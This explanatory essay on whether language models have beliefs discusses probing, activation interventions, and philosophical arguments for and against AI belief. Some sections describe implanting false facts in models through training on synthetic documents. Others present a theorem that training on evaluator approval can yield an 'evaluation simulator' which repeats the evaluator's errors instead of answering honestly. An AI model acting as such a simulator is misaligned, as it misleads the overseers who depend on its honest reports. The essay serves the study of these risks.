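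Use requires the state to affect the model's output in the way a belief should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone leaving the house in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper. If researchers shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model should start recommending the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark ran a simpler test of this kind, in which they altered the activations that seemed to encode truth and measured how this changed a model's probabilities for answering "True" or "False".

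Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder here than in Othello. A model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive may have the same belief but output opposite statements, so we need to know a model's goal before we can say how a change of belief should affect its output. McCarthy had the same difficulty when he required a machine's actions and communications to serve the goals we ascribe to it.

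### Giving a model a new belief

Researchers can also choose a fact and try to make a model believe it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in language models and measured how deeply the models held them. They tested whether a model used the new fact in related questions, including estimates that depended on it only indirectly, and whether it kept to the fact when challenged. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the fact in the same way as things it had learned in ordinary training.

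Stating a new fact in a prompt, or editing the few weights that seemed to store the old one, produced only shallow changes. Further training on many artificial documents written as if the new fact were true often worked much better, and the model then treated the fact much like its other knowledge. But when the new fact contradicted basic knowledge about the world, the model more readily stopped affirming it, and probes could distinguish it from genuine knowledge.

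Unlike a single question, these tests check coherence and use. A model that has only learned to give one new answer is like the table robot after an engineer corrects one of its 380 entries.

### What rewarding true answers cannot guarantee

It would be much simpler to train a model to report its beliefs honestly and then ask it. Researchers call this task eliciting latent knowledge, because the model might know things that its developers do not. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that a natural way of doing it cannot guarantee success.

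They define an honest answer as the most probable one by the agent's own lights. If o is what the agent observes, then y is an honest answer to a question about Y when

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other answer y′,

where the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer can be false. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman is honest when he wrongly calls a player offside.

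Suppose developers train the delivery robot to answer "Is Door 3 locked?" The robot can feel the bolt. The caretaker who marks its answers is in another room and can see only the lamp above the door, which should be red when the door is locked. She gives the robot a point whenever its answer agrees with her best guess.

| Situation | Bolt | Lamp | Honest answer | Answer the caretaker would give |
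|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Locked | Red | Locked | Locked |
| Training | Unlocked | Green | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| Later, when the lamp sticks | Unlocked | Red | Unlocked | Locked |

A robot that gives honest answers and a robot that predicts the caretaker's answers both get full marks in training. They differ only when the lamp sticks. Friedl and colleagues call the second robot an evaluation simulator. Their main theorem has three conditions:

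- Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations.
- The training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents. As far as the developers know, it could produce any agent that performs optimally in all the training situations.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals, giving the true answer and matching the evaluator. Since the evaluator is always right in training, the same behaviour is best for both goals. The training method could therefore produce an agent that pursues the second goal. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong, and this agent repeats the mistake.

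The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it shows that dishonesty is possible but not how likely it is. It also doesn't apply to a training method known to favour honest agents, perhaps because the developers can inspect the agent's internal states as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues recommend research on using such inspections as feedback.

A companion theorem has the stronger conclusion that every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. For example, if the lamp sticks on red every Monday, the robot gets a point on Mondays only by answering "locked", even when it has felt that the bolt is open. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the agent makes a single decision, the best decision depends on how probable various conditions are, and the decision affects the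 reward only directly.

Both results assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that the agent is right about what it observes, and that questions concern only the values of variables. Researchers studying the Othello network started with the wrong categories even though the board has only 64 squares, so we can't take the first assumption for granted. If it fails, it may not even be clear what an honest answer would be.

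The theorems are about training agents, but a similar ambiguity affects probes. If researchers train a probe only on sentences that people have labelled correctly, "true" and "what the labellers would call true" fit the labels equally well. Herrmann and Levinstein raised this problem when they said that a probe might detect what most Westerners believe. An intervention does not always resolve the ambiguity, because a model could also use its information about what people believe to choose its answers.

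The companion theorem relies on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Roughly, they proved that an agent that performs nearly optimally under every change in its environment must have learned a nearly correct model of what causes what. This is compatible with the orbit study, because Vafa and colleagues' network predicted positions well only in solar systems like those in its training data. That is much easier than coping with every change, so the network could do it without Newton's law.

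### Sceptical and permissive readings

Some sceptics deny that a language model could have beliefs. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, for example, argued that a bare-bones model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and one result was a brain that often tracks the truth. The Othello network supports their reply, since it was trained only to predict moves, yet it came to use a record of the board.

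A sceptic can make a better case from the details of the experiments. The Othello network seems to work out the board with many local rules, its training did not help it use the board for new tasks, and the orbit network produced a different force law for each sample. On this reading, training gives a network whatever regularities are enough for its task, and we exaggerate when we describe those regularities in general sentences. This argument is strong for those networks but weaker for large language models, which are trained to predict text on almost every subject, so their training is more likely to favour using the same information in many ways.

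Ma and Valton (2023), in *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, give a more permissive account. They compare a belief to a hard drive, which can be made of metal platters or memory chips as long as it stores information the computer can use. Similarly, a state is a belief mainly because of its function. Someone who believes a sentence is disposed to reason and act in ways that make sense if the sentence is true. By this standard, a medical program may believe that there is a 75% chance that a patient has a certain condition. They would accept the term "belief-like states" instead, and think their argument would lose little.

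List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, likewise asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as an intentional agent, one that acts on beliefs and desires. He thinks a system made of mindless components can still be such an agent, because people are made of mindless cells. He also thinks it doesn't matter whether the system processes symbols or runs on a neural network.

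Even on the permissive account, we need the same experiments to decide which beliefs to ascribe to a network. The orbit network is disposed to predict planets' positions correctly, so Ma and Valton's account would allow us to say it believes Mars will be in a certain place next week. But the network is not disposed to give answers that make sense if Newton's law is true, so the account gives us no reason to say it believes the law.

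The Othello network is a harder case. It acts as though B4 is "mine" whenever it predicts a move, but a person who believed this could also use the belief to count the discs. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on a similar task, classifying boards by whether they held more black discs or more white ones. The networks that had done better on the inductive bias probe also learned this task better. We may therefore need to ascribe more of a belief about the board to some networks than to others, even when they all predict legal moves about equally well.
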